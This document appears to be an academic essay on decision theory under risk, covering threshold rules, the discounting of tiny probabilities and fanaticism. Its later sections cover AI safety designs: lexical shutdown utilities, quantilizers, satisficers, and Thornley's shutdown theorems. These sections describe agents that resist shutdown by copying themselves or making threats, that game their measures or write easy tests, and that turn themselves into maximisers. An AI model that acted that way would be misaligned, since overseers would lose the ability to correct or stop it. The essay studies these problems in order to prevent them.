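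Priorities that require an act, instead of forbidding one, lead to the opposite problem. Suppose the donor can give $10,000 to each of two struggling artists, and each gift would give its recipient a 4% chance of producing a masterpiece. With a threshold of 5%, each gift on its own is a mistake, because the money would do more good among the poor. But the two gifts together have a 7.84% chance of producing at least one masterpiece, so the donor ought to make both.

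### Which acts to count together

One reply is to apply the threshold to the whole plan, so that the sniper may shoot one skier but not both. The second group of ten people then dies because she has saved the first, although the case for saving them is just as strong. If she had seen the skiers in the other order, the first group would have died instead.

The consequences are worse over a longer series. Suppose courts convict only defendants whose chance of innocence is at most one in 20,000, a far stricter standard than any real court applies. If each convicted defendant's chance of innocence is exactly one in 20,000, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person passes 5% after 1,026 convictions, and from then on nobody may be punished. If each juror instead counts only the convictions he has taken part in, the standard of proof will vary between jurors. Someone who has already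 voted to convict a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence may need to be 99% sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new juror needs only 95%.

Elga's Sally could let her refusal of an earlier bet decide her answer to a later one without giving up anything she preferred, whereas the sniper has to let ten people die.

The opposite reply is to apply the threshold to each act separately, which permits both shots. But suppose the sniper has only one bullet and can hit both skiers with it. Killing them is now a single act with a 7.84% risk, so the theory forbids it. It seems absurd to forbid this while permitting her to kill them with two bullets.

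Aboodi, Borer and Enoch proposed in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each person who might be wronged. Neither skier has more than a 4% chance of being wrongly killed, so the sniper may shoot both, with one bullet or two. The courts may also continue, since each innocent person's chance of being punished can stay low even if the system will almost certainly punish someone innocent.

The problem can still arise if two acts each put the same person at risk. Huemer also gives a case in which the proposal has a much worse result. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and a soldier in a just war can force the enemy to surrender in two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The brother's risk is above the threshold and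 nobody in the cities faces a risk above it, so the rule forbids shooting the brother but permits destroying a city.

Destroying a city is strictly dominated on any ranking that counts fewer innocent deaths as better. It kills a million innocent people whichever city the computer chooses, whereas shooting the brother kills at most one. If the soldier must use one of the two tactics, the rule requires the dominated one.

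### Giving up the absolute priority

Huemer concludes that the priority should not be absolute. If certain violation of the higher value counts against an act with some finite weight W, then a chance p of violating it should count with weight p × W. Suppose killing an innocent skier is as bad as letting 50 people die. The 4% risk then counts as 0.04 × 50 = 2 deaths, fewer than the ten lives the shot saves. Both shots together count as four deaths and save 20 people, so the sniper may fire both, regardless of the number of bullets.

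But the sniper would then also be right to kill a skier she knew to be innocent if that saved more than 50 people. An absolutist will reject this. Huemer replies that it is unclear what evidence supports absolutism over a theory that allows such exceptions only in extreme cases.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) and Black (2020), as described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offer a way to keep the ban on knowingly killing an innocent person for certain without a lexical rule. The value of saving lives approaches a ceiling as the number of lives grows, and the disvalue of killing an innocent person is greater than that ceiling. For example, saving lives might never be worth more than 100 in total, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved could then justify killing someone for certain, but a large enough number could justify a risk of up to 10% of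 doing so.

The result depends on how quickly the value levels off. Suppose saving n people is worth 100n/(n + 10), so that saving ten is worth 50 and saving 20 is worth about 67. One shot has an expected disvalue of 0.04 × 1,000 = 40, so the sniper should fire it. A second shot has the same expected disvalue but adds only about 17, so she should let the second group die. Her choice is the same whether she uses one bullet or two, and she is maximising expected utility, so she does not take a dominated option. This is also consistent with Huemer's principle about pairs of acts, because on this scale the value of each shot depends on whether she fires the other.

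The theory counts the second ten people a third as much as the first ten. But someone's life doesn't seem less worth saving because the sniper has already saved ten others, whereas a person may reasonably want another slice of cake less after eating two. A designer could make the value level off slowly enough that the sniper would save both groups, but the same problem would arise with larger numbers.

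Other philosophers doubt that expected utility can capture these moral views. Someone who recklessly endangers a stranger may have wronged him even if no harm results. If so, the badness of an outcome depends partly on how likely other outcomes were, whereas expected utility theory assigns each outcome a utility independent of its probability. Hansson (2003) instead asks whether the risk belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person who bears it. Ordinary driving could pass this test, because pedestrians also benefit from cars and ambulances. The test is less useful to the sniper, because her question is about two particular people, not a practice that everyone shares.

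### Ignoring very small chances

In 2018, Lee-Stronach had combined a lexical rule with a different repair, in which the agent ignores sufficiently small probabilities. The woman with the car could then drive to the airport. Philosophers also use this policy without a lexical rule, to resist gambles on enormous prizes. An agent who maximises expected value would give up the certainty of saving one life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving two billion, because the gamble saves two lives on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Nicholas J. J. Smith and Bradley Monton as recent defenders of ignoring such small chances.

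The simplest version of the policy can permit a dominated option. Suppose an agent ignores every outcome whose probability is below one in a million, and an event E has a probability of one in ten million.

| Option | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ticket | $100 | $100 |
| Ticket with a bonus | $1,100 | $100 |

Both tickets are worth $100 to her, so she may take the plain one, although the one with the bonus is never worse and could be better. If very small chances could break ties, she would take the bonus ticket, because nothing else distinguishes the two. But according to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, a rule with this tie-breaker still violates dominance in more complicated cases.

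The next example shows how that can happen. Both options depend on a fair coin toss and pay nothing on tails. On heads, the flat prize pays $50, and the numbered prize pays $100 plus a random whole number of cents from one to a million. The numbered prize can therefore be any amount from $100.01 to $10,100, in one-cent steps, each with a probability of one in two million.

The agent ignores all of them, which leaves only the chance of getting nothing on tails. She therefore values the numbered prize at nothing and the flat prize at $25, and must take the flat prize. Yet the numbered prize pays at least $50 more on heads and the same on tails. A tie-break does not help because she does not value the two prizes equally. If the organisers withheld the extra cents and always paid exactly $100 on heads, the numbered prize would be worse, but she would now prefer it to the flat prize because the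 chance of getting $100 would be 1/2.

She could ignore unlikely states instead of unlikely outcomes, but then whether she ignores any given risk depends on how narrowly she describes it. An online *Summary* of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* gives the example of human extinction. The chance that an asteroid will cause it on 4 January 2055 is below any reasonable threshold, while the chance that a pandemic will cause it this century may well be above the threshold. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that rules that ignore unlikely states cannot escape this problem, and that ignoring even very remote possibilities greatly harms an agent's ability to make rational decisions.

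Dividing the states according to the outcomes of the two options being compared can produce cyclic preferences. In the following example, cases 1 and 2 each have a probability of six in ten million.

| Gamble | Case 1 | Case 2 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Y | $1 | $10 million + $1 | $1 |
| Z | $2 | $2 | $2 |

X is better than Y only in case 1, which the agent ignores, so she prefers Y. Y is better than Z only in case 2, which she also ignores, so she prefers Z. Cases 1 and 2 each pay $10 million under X and $2 under Z, so when she compares X with Z, she treats them as one state with a probability of 12 in ten million, which is above her threshold. X is then worth $12 on average, so she prefers it to Z. Like the sniper, she accepts two small changes separately but rejects their combination. Her preferences also form a cycle, so the dean could profit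 from her in the same way as from the academic's three contracts.

### Kosonen's money pumps

Tail discounting is a more careful version, in which the agent ranks all of an option's possible outcomes from best to worst and ignores a small slice of probability at each end. In the coin case, she would ignore only the two largest numbered prizes, so she would rightly prefer the numbered prize to the flat one. Splitting an outcome into many similar ones no longer causes the agent to ignore it, because the pieces stay next to each other in the ranking.

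But tail discounting does not protect her over a series of choices. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) argues that ignoring small probabilities violates both independence and continuity, which leaves an agent open to money pumps. Kosonen considers various ways of avoiding exploitation and concludes that the pump based on independence undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities.

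An invented example shows how breaking independence can cost an agent money. If a fair coin lands tails, she gets nothing. If it lands heads, she chooses between $10 and a ticket with a 1.5 in a million chance of winning $30 million. Before the toss, someone offers to remove the ticket if she pays $1, which would leave her only the $10 on heads.

If the coin lands heads, the chance of winning is above her threshold of one in a million. Tail discounting subtracts one in a million from that chance, and the remainder is still worth $15, so she would take the ticket. But before the toss, the chance that the coin lands heads and the ticket then wins is only 0.75 in a million. She ignores that chance, so a plan that ends with the ticket seems worthless to her. She foresees that she will take the ticket unless someone removes it, so she pays to have it removed.

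| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1, then take $10 | $9 | −$1 |
| Pay nothing, then take $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Pay nothing, then take the ticket | The ticket | $0 |

She would have been $1 better off however the coin landed if she had refused to pay and then taken the $10. Her rule requires a dominated plan, as the worst-case rule did when she paid an informant to stay silent. She could avoid this by resolving to take the $10, but on heads she would have to turn down a ticket that she preferred by then. An agent who maximises average winnings would value the ticket at $45 both before and after the toss, and would not pay to lose it.

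Small chances can also add up. If someone takes a one in two million risk of death ten times a day for 50 years, and ignores it each time, the chance that one of those risks kills her is nearly 9%. She could avoid this by assessing her whole life as a single plan, but then she would have to count risks she was supposed to be free to ignore.

### The cost of counting them

These problems do not show that an agent should let very small chances govern her decisions, a policy known as fanaticism. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* defines it as the view that any certain gain, however large, is worth giving up for even a tiny chance of some sufficiently greater value, with nothing otherwise. Barrett notes that this looks like an obvious counterexample to expected value theory.

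Moral decisions often involve such chances. A trivial act, like delaying a stranger at a crossing, has a tiny chance of causing or preventing the birth of a future dictator. A person may also give a little credence to a moral theory that makes one of her choices immensely important. If she multiplies probabilities by stakes without limit, that theory could settle the choice even though she is almost sure it is false.

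In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory requires the agent to give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory permits her to pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On any other theory, betterness is not transitive.

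An agent who can save one life for certain is offered a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the number of lives by ten but lowers the chance of saving them by 1% of its current value. Each looks excellent on its own, but after 2,062 trades the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion. If every trade is an improvement and betterness is transitive, she should prefer the final gamble to the certain rescue. To avoid this conclusion, she must refuse at least one of the trades or reject transitivity.

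People sensibly avoid being very timid or very reckless in daily life. Francis's *Summary* of the paper points out that it would be unreasonably timid to run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car on the way to the shop. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party to celebrate winning the lottery tomorrow. But a theory has to apply to every trade in the series, and being moderate in ordinary cases does not determine where she should stop.

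Unlike a threshold, which makes her stop abruptly, a ceiling on value makes her stop gradually. She still maximises expected utility, so the ceiling does not expose her to Kosonen's pump, but it can make her very timid. On the earlier scale, where saving n lives has a value of 100n/(n + 10), a chance of saving 1,000 people is better than a 1% lower chance of saving any finite number, because the first thousand lives already provide more than 99% of the possible value.

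There is also a positive argument for letting small chances count. Suppose an agent can either benefit one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one in a million chance of benefiting all of them, with a slightly larger benefit for each. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way, but would gain more under the second option. If what is better for each person is better overall, the agent should take the gamble, although it will almost certainly help nobody. Anyone who rejects it has to explain why they would choose the option that is worse from every individual's point of view.

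This argument is strong when the probabilities are known, as in a lottery. It gives less support to gambles whose probabilities are guesses, because a guess of one in a billion could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The possibility of such errors is a reason to be cautious about the numbers, but it doesn't justify treating every small probability as zero.

### A lexical rule for a machine

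*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes a lexical rule for an artificial agent that must accept an instruction to shut down. "Non-Archimedean" means that some values are infinitely greater than others, so no amount of the lesser adds up to the greater.

In their model, a human instructs a robot either to shut down or to stay on. Each of the robot's options specifies whether it shuts down and what it does about its task. The robot must never block a shutdown the human wants or cause one she does not want. Its preferences about shutdown and its preferences about the task must also be independent of each other. Given the usual conditions on preferences, this independence means that an option's utility is the sum of one number for shutdown and another for the task.

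They prove that the robot can meet these requirements only if the number for shutdown depends on what the human has asked for. A fixed preference for staying on would lead the robot to resist some shutdowns, and a fixed preference for shutting down would lead it to cause some. The designer can instead add a bonus for staying on or shutting down as the human has asked. Benavoli and colleagues warn that a robot may not learn this pattern from examples of human choices, especially if the examples leave out what the human had asked for. They would therefore build the pattern in and let the robot learn only the value of tasks.

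The bonus must be larger than anything the robot could gain by disobeying. Suppose each task is worth up to 10 and the bonus is 25. If disobeying lets the robot finish two more tasks, it gains at most 20 and gives up 25, so it obeys. With three more tasks, it could gain 30 and would refuse to shut down. A designer who does not know how many tasks the robot may face cannot choose a finite bonus that is sure to be large enough. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because an excellent cup of coffee and a terrible one would both have infinite value as long as the robot obeyed.

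A two-column utility solves this problem. The first column is 1 if the robot follows the instruction and 0 if it does not, and the second is the total value of its tasks. No amount of task value can outweigh disobedience, but when two options have the same first column, the robot prefers the one with the higher task value.

Benavoli and colleagues suggest that the same structure could rank a developer's general instructions to a language model above a user's requests. They acknowledge that other absolute rules would be harder to apply. A robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive out for coffee, for the same reason the woman could not take her friend to the airport. They think a shutdown instruction is easier to manage because its meaning is fairly clear and people can prepare for its consequences. If an aircraft's autopilot shuts down, for example, a qualified pilot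 has to be ready to take over.

Even with a clear instruction, the problem of risk remains, because they assume that the robot knows what the human wants and controls whether it complies. The human errors they allow for affect only judgments about tasks. A real robot could mishear an instruction or miss one while out of range. If one route to the café carried a two in a billion chance of missing a shutdown signal, and another carried a one in a billion chance, a strict lexical rule would make the robot take the second, however late the coffee arrived. The robot might never set out if testing its receiver once more would lower the chance further. They leave open how to implement their proposal, and any implementation would have to deal with this problem.

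Their argument also does not show that only a lexical rule can secure obedience. For any known limit on the number of tasks, a large enough bonus for obedience leads to the same choices as a lexical rule. Even without such a limit, the designer could cap the total value of tasks, as Lazar and Lee-Stronach did for lives saved. If all tasks together could never be worth more than 100, and obedience were worth 100 million, no amount of work would justify certain disobedience. The robot could still go out for coffee, because it would accept up to a one-in-a-million chance of disobeying if the work were valuable enough.

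Each additional task would then matter less to the robot than the last, so after a lot of work it might stop taking even tiny risks to do more. The designer would also have to decide how large a risk of disobedience to allow. If a single refusal could be catastrophic, even a one-in-a-million risk might be too high. But every increase in the value of obedience would make the robot give up more useful work to avoid smaller risks.

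## Drawing from the better actions instead of taking the best: limited optimisation

Once the robot with the two-column utility has obeyed, it does whatever scores highest in the second column, even if its designer has measured the value of its tasks wrongly. Several researchers have therefore proposed machines that do not look for the highest score.

### A measure that is wrong at the top

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects examples of the problem. A program trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game Coastrunners never finished the race. It went round in a small circle and kept hitting the same boost. Simulated creatures that evolved to walk as fast as possible grew large legs and fell over.

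Suppose a measure hugely overrates one action in ten thousand and rates the rest correctly. Someone who picks an action at random will almost never pick the overrated one, but a maximiser will always pick it, because the error puts it at the top. Goodhart's law, from economics, is that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance how far one can optimise for a measure before this happens, and conclude that general-purpose AI systems need a limit on optimisation.

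### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a limit in a 2016 workshop paper. Her quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people take and how often they take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one action at random from that fraction, preserving the actions' relative frequencies. With a distribution of human actions, a quantilizer with q equal to 1 imitates people. As q approaches zero, its choice approaches the best action that people ever take.

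One of Taylor's examples is a machine that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. The figures here are invented.

| Action | How often people take it | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Rig prices and cause a crash | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Exploit a rare pricing error | 99 in 10,000 | 60 |
| Make an ordinary trade | 9,900 in 10,000 | 5 |

A maximiser rigs prices. A quantilizer with q = 1/100 keeps the first two rows, which together make up exactly 1% of what people do. It rigs prices with probability 1/100 and otherwise exploits the pricing error, so its average profit is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 60 = 69.4, compared with about 5.6 for people.

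If several actions tie at the cut-off, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their probabilities under the trusted distribution.

### The bound on harm

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) a cost that the measure leaves out, which is never negative. The quantilizer divides the probability of every action above the cut-off by q and never draws an action below it. An action at the cut-off gets something in between. So for every action,

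Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution. If people cause a harm once in 10,000 actions, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of causing it. The trading machine reaches this limit because price-rigging is above the cut-off.

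The proof does not depend on how the machine ranks the actions, so the bound holds however wrong the measure is. The designer needs to know how much harm actions drawn from the trusted distribution cause on average, but not where the measure is wrong.

Taylor also proved that no other method scores higher on the measure under the same limit. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, the best policy is the quantilizer's, which raises the probability of the top-ranked action to its limit, then that of the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

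A smaller q raises the score but loosens the bound. Suppose the measured values of people's actions are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the hidden harm of an action averages 0.5.

| q | Average measured value | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 1/10 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 1/100 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |

The guarantee is 100 − 50q − 0.5/q, which is highest at q = 1/10. A designer who chooses this value is following the worst-case rule, because she judges each method by the most harmful way the hidden damage could be distributed. Carey sets up the problem the same way. Like the coin toss between two opposite bets on rain, the random draw helps because it prevents any single error in the measure from ruining everything.

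### Drawing a dominated action

Suppose a machine has to order a hundred light bulbs, and two shops sell identical ones, but one charges a dollar more. If both orders are in the top fraction of actions it draws from, the machine may place the more expensive one. That order is strictly dominated because it costs a dollar more in every state.

If the designer deleted dominated actions before the draw, the machine would become a maximiser again whenever it could predict each action's outcome with certainty. Every action that scores below the best would then be dominated according to the measure, so only the top-scoring actions would remain. For example, if the trading profits are certain, price-rigging dominates both of the other actions.

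An action that is dominated according to a flawed measure may still be the better one. Buying the more expensive bulbs is a real loss only because the measure happens to be right about bulbs. The designer could safely replace the more expensive order with the cheaper one if she knew that they differed only in price, but that requires knowledge of hidden harms, and the bound was meant to hold without it.

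### When the bound is worthless

If people cause a harm once in 50 actions and q is 1/100, the bound on the quantilizer's probability of causing it is 2, which rules out nothing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the quantilizer's draw to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The draw is safe only if the distribution consists mostly of safe actions, and the paper leaves open where trusted distributions would come from. Records of human traders, for instance, may be a poor guide to what is safe for a machine that places thousands of orders a second.

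Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the measure's errors. Suppose half of people's actions are 1,000 worse than they look and the other half are 1,000 better. The errors average zero, but the quantilizer might end up drawing only from the bad half. If the errors have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee. If the hidden part of an action's value has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or maximising guarantees more than a quantilizer does.

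Repeated choices are a further problem. Suppose a disaster requires four unusual steps in a row, and people take each with probability 1/100. They take all four only once in 100 million attempts. If each step ranks highest when its turn comes, a machine that quantilizes each choice separately with q = 1/100 is certain to take all four. Each draw can multiply the probability of a step by at most 100, but four draws can multiply the probability of the whole sequence by 100⁴, or 100 million.

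The machine could instead draw one complete four-step plan from the top 1% and follow it to the end. The probability of disaster would then be at most 1 in a million. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated choices and shows how to compute it efficiently, but assumes that costs are independent. The four-step disaster seems to violate that assumption, because its cost comes from the combination of steps.

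### Three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three games where the measure differed from the true score. A car between two hills earned points for being far to the right, but its real task was to reach the finish quickly. A hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, but it was supposed to move forward and stay up. A pinball program earned the ordinary game score, but the true score subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the top-ranked part of a set of human attempts, which numbered 901 for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

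In all three games, a program trained to maximise the measure did well on it but badly on the true score, and the quantilizers beat it on the true score. Compared with a program that imitated all the human attempts, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two games. The comparison with imitation matters more, because anyone with the human records could simply imitate them. The theory did not predict this pattern, since only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee.

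### The satisficer that builds a maximiser

A simpler design sets a level of expected utility and lets the machine take any action that reaches it. Stuart Armstrong objects in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that this rule permits maximising, which also reaches the level. It may be easier for a machine that can rewrite itself to become a maximiser than to work out a good strategy without changing itself. It could also build a separate maximiser, which might keep maximising after the level had been reached.

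A reader's comment on the post gives a case where a satisficer has to change. A contestant on a game show needs an expected prize of 9 paperclips. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss, and if she wins she can either take 9 or refuse and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected prize at the start is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her level. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9, which raises her expected prize to 9. But she could also reach her level by resolving in advance to refuse the 9 and remaining a satisficer in everything else. The case therefore shows that she needs resolute choice, but not that she needs to maximise in general.

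The designer could instead make the machine's utility stop rising at 9 paperclips. Like the seller who did not care how far above 80 the price was, this machine is already a maximiser. It would not try to fill the universe with paperclips, but it might count its paperclips over and over to be surer that it had nine. It would reject some gambles that reach the level the first design requires. For example, a one in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of 10 paperclips, which reaches that level even though the gamble will almost certainly produce nothing.

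Setting the level is also difficult. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, simulated a satisficer that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of a reward. It scores each option by multiplying the option's share of past trials by its average reward minus the level, then picks the option with the highest score. Suppose it has tried one option 80 times, with an average reward of 0.5, and another 20 times, with an average of 0.3. If the level is 0.4, the scores are 0.08 and −0.02, so it stays with the first option, but if the level is 0.6, they are −0.08 and −0.06, so it switches to the second.

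In the simulations, the satisficer never settled on one option when no option could reach the level, and adjusting the level in response to evidence reduced its losses. If the level lies between the averages of the best and second-best options, only the best option reaches it, and satisficing amounts to maximising. The simulations did not include a flawed measure, so they show how well a satisficer performs but not how safe it is.

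According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer can avoid Armstrong's objection. It will rarely build a maximiser if people rarely do, even though building one may be an excellent way to reach a given level. This protection again depends on how good the trusted distribution is.

### Staying inside a range

Armstrong later described a machine that keeps its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, a post from 2017, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the expected utility must be between 4 and 6. Chance removes one action, and the machine chooses between the other two. It can settle its choices in advance in eight ways, including these four:

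| Policy | From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the higher | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |
| Always the lower | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| First circular policy | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Second circular policy | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The remaining four policies average 3.33 or 6.67, so only the two circular policies are acceptable. Neither fits any ranking of the three actions. The machine could also pick at random each time, which averages 5.

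The upper limit rules out the maximising policy, which a satisficer's minimum level would allow. But Armstrong points out that the machine may still mix an extreme policy with a useless one. If seizing every available resource is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0, a coin toss between them has an expected value of 5. He concedes that in this respect the design is no real improvement on a satisficer. Like the agent who followed the worst-case rule, the machine may also do better by avoiding information if it cannot commit itself before it learns the facts.

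### Passing a target down

A machine can also aim at a target over a long series of actions. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for this. The user sets a target for the average total of some quantity, and the machine adjusts the target as it goes. The algorithm needs a model of the environment with known probabilities and a finite number of situations, none of which can recur.

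Suppose a robot should fetch an average of 50 boxes per shift. It starts by calculating the lowest and highest average totals it could achieve after each possible first step.

| First step | Lowest average total | Highest average total |
|---|---|---|
| Aisle A | 0 | 40 |
| Aisle B | 30 | 70 |
| Aisle C | 55 | 100 |

The robot starts by proposing any step. If it proposes aisle B, it can keep the target of 50. If it proposes aisle A, the closest total to 50 it can reach is 40, so it also needs an aisle with a total above 50, such as aisle C, where the closest is 55. It then goes to A with probability 1/3 and to C with probability 2/3, for an average of 1/3 × 40 + 2/3 × 55 = 50.

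Suppose the robot goes to aisle B and picks up 10 boxes. The next shelves are equally likely to be full, in which case it can fetch between 30 and 90 more, or sparse, in which case it can fetch between 10 and 30 more. The target of 50 was halfway between 30 and 70, so the robot again sets its target at the midpoint, which is 60 more boxes if the shelves are full and 20 if they are sparse. The average total is still 10 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 50. The robot repeats the procedure at each later step.

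The algorithm guarantees only the average, and with these targets the robot's expected total at the end of the shift is either 70 or 30 boxes. It could reduce the spread, with the same average, by aiming for 50 more boxes when the shelves are full and 30 more when they are sparse. But it would then have to do the most it can whenever the shelves were sparse, which the design is meant to avoid.

Users will usually give a range instead of a single number, and the algorithm shifts and shrinks the range to fit each step. A satisficer's range runs from its aspiration level up to the highest attainable total, so maximising is always acceptable. Because the algorithm shrinks ranges, even a machine that starts with such a range may later have one that excludes the maximum. The algorithm also differs from a quantilizer in that it needs no trusted distribution and delivers a stated average, but puts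 no limit on hidden harm. For example, the robot would average 50 boxes if it tossed a coin to choose between doing nothing and following the most reckless plan for fetching 100.

The algorithm's safety therefore depends on how it chooses the steps it proposes. Dima and colleagues suggest that it could favour steps close to a default policy learned from people, or avoid situations in which a malfunction could make events very unpredictable. They advise against simply maximising any of these criteria and would instead combine them in a weighted random choice. The algorithm also handles goals that involve several quantities, such as buying ten apples or oranges in total for at most a euro each.

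The robot gives up nothing by not fetching 70 boxes if the user wanted only 50, but if the user would have liked more, it is like the seller who took 80 when she could have had 100.

### Whether such machines maximise anyway

A common argument is that all these designs are really maximisers, because any agent that never loses pointlessly must have a policy that, taken as a whole, maximises some utility function.

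The claim is trivially true in one sense, because any behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to that behaviour and 0 to any other. But we can't tell from such a function whether the machine will rig the market. The claim is worrying only if the machine has a fixed ranking of outcomes and looks for the highest-ranked one.

A quantilizer does not fit that description. A maximiser has reason to choose at random only among options that tie, and it could just as well take the most dangerous of those every time. A quantilizer cannot do that. If its random choices expressed a preference for the mixture over each action in it, that preference would violate independence. By its own measure, it also accepts pointless losses, as when it buys the more expensive bulbs. Its defenders can accept the argument's premise and reply that these losses are worth accepting to limit harms that the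 measure leaves out.

### The cost in performance

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a practical reason for rejecting both satisficers and quantilizers. It predicts, without measuring it, that they would perform significantly worse because they restrict all of a machine's planning and execution, and it does not expect them to be worth the loss in performance. It also notes that most methods of limiting optimisation have not been tested in frontier systems.

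The mathematics of the quantilizer gives the prediction some support, because the limit on rare harms also applies to rare successes. Suppose one in a billion of the research plans people might write would lead to an important new drug. With q = 1/100, the machine has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of drawing such a plan. To draw one reliably, it would need a q of about one in a billion, and the bound would then allow a harm with a probability of one in 10,000 to become certain. This drawback is much smaller for routine work, where the best 1% of what people do is good enough.

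DeepMind is more hopeful about training that limits how far ahead a machine is rewarded for planning. Suppose a program writes tests and then writes code to pass them. If both steps are rewarded based on the final result, the program can learn to write easy tests. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) instead had an overseer reward each step according to whether it looked useful. DeepMind reports that this prevented language-model agents from cheating over several steps, including in the test-writing example. Such a program still maximises at each step, and it may miss good long-term plans whose early steps don't look useful to the overseer.

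It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer, and a reply in Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that developers who train language models on human ratings already penalise them for drifting from their original behaviour. But that penalty applies to the average drift and does not cap the increase in each action's probability, so a very rare action could still become much more common. A machine could come closer to Taylor's design by drawing 1,000 actions from a trusted model and picking one of the ten best at random. This is feasible when q is 1/100, but if q were one in a billion, the machine would have to draw at least a billion actions for every choice.

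## An agent that is neutral about when it is shut down

Even a machine with limited optimisation may do harm, and its owners will then want to switch it off. A capable machine might try to stop them, whatever its goal, because, as the AI researcher Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues described what is now called the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

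Some systems are easy to shut down. Thornley's example in *The shutdown problem* (2024) is DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which does not know that people can switch it off and could not stop them if it did. An agent that understands the world and can use the internet might resist shutdown by copying itself to another server, making threats or disabling its off-switch. Thornley places the problem in what he calls constructive decision theory, which asks how we want artificial agents to behave and how we can create agents that do.

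### Why indifference is a knife edge

He proves three theorems about agents that meet some ordinary-looking conditions. The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of a press is 50% if it does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent one and 90% if it tries to cause one. If it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, it will try to prevent a press, because that raises the chance of the outcome it prefers from 50% to 90%. It will try to cause a press for the same reason if it prefers what would follow one. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers higher chances of what it prefers, and does not object to tampering with the button in itself.

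The agent might therefore be safe if it had no preference either way. The second theorem implies that such cases are rare when preferences are complete and transitive. Suppose an agent can discover from zero to five facts in either a short run, which ends in early shutdown, or a long run. In runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. A short run can be paired with a long one in 36 ways, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. If three facts in a short run are exactly as good as two in a long run, then four in a short run are better than two in a long run. Even if a designer balanced the two sides perfectly, one extra fact on either side would give the agent a reason to interfere.

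The third theorem concerns agents that will give up something now for more later, as any useful agent must. Suppose an agent would discover one fewer fact today in order to discover three more tomorrow. Suppose it is also indifferent between discovering five facts on each day and discovering five today and then shutting down. It prefers four facts today and eight tomorrow to five on each day, so it also prefers four today and eight tomorrow to five today followed by shutdown. It would therefore give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. The more patient the agent, the more it would give up.

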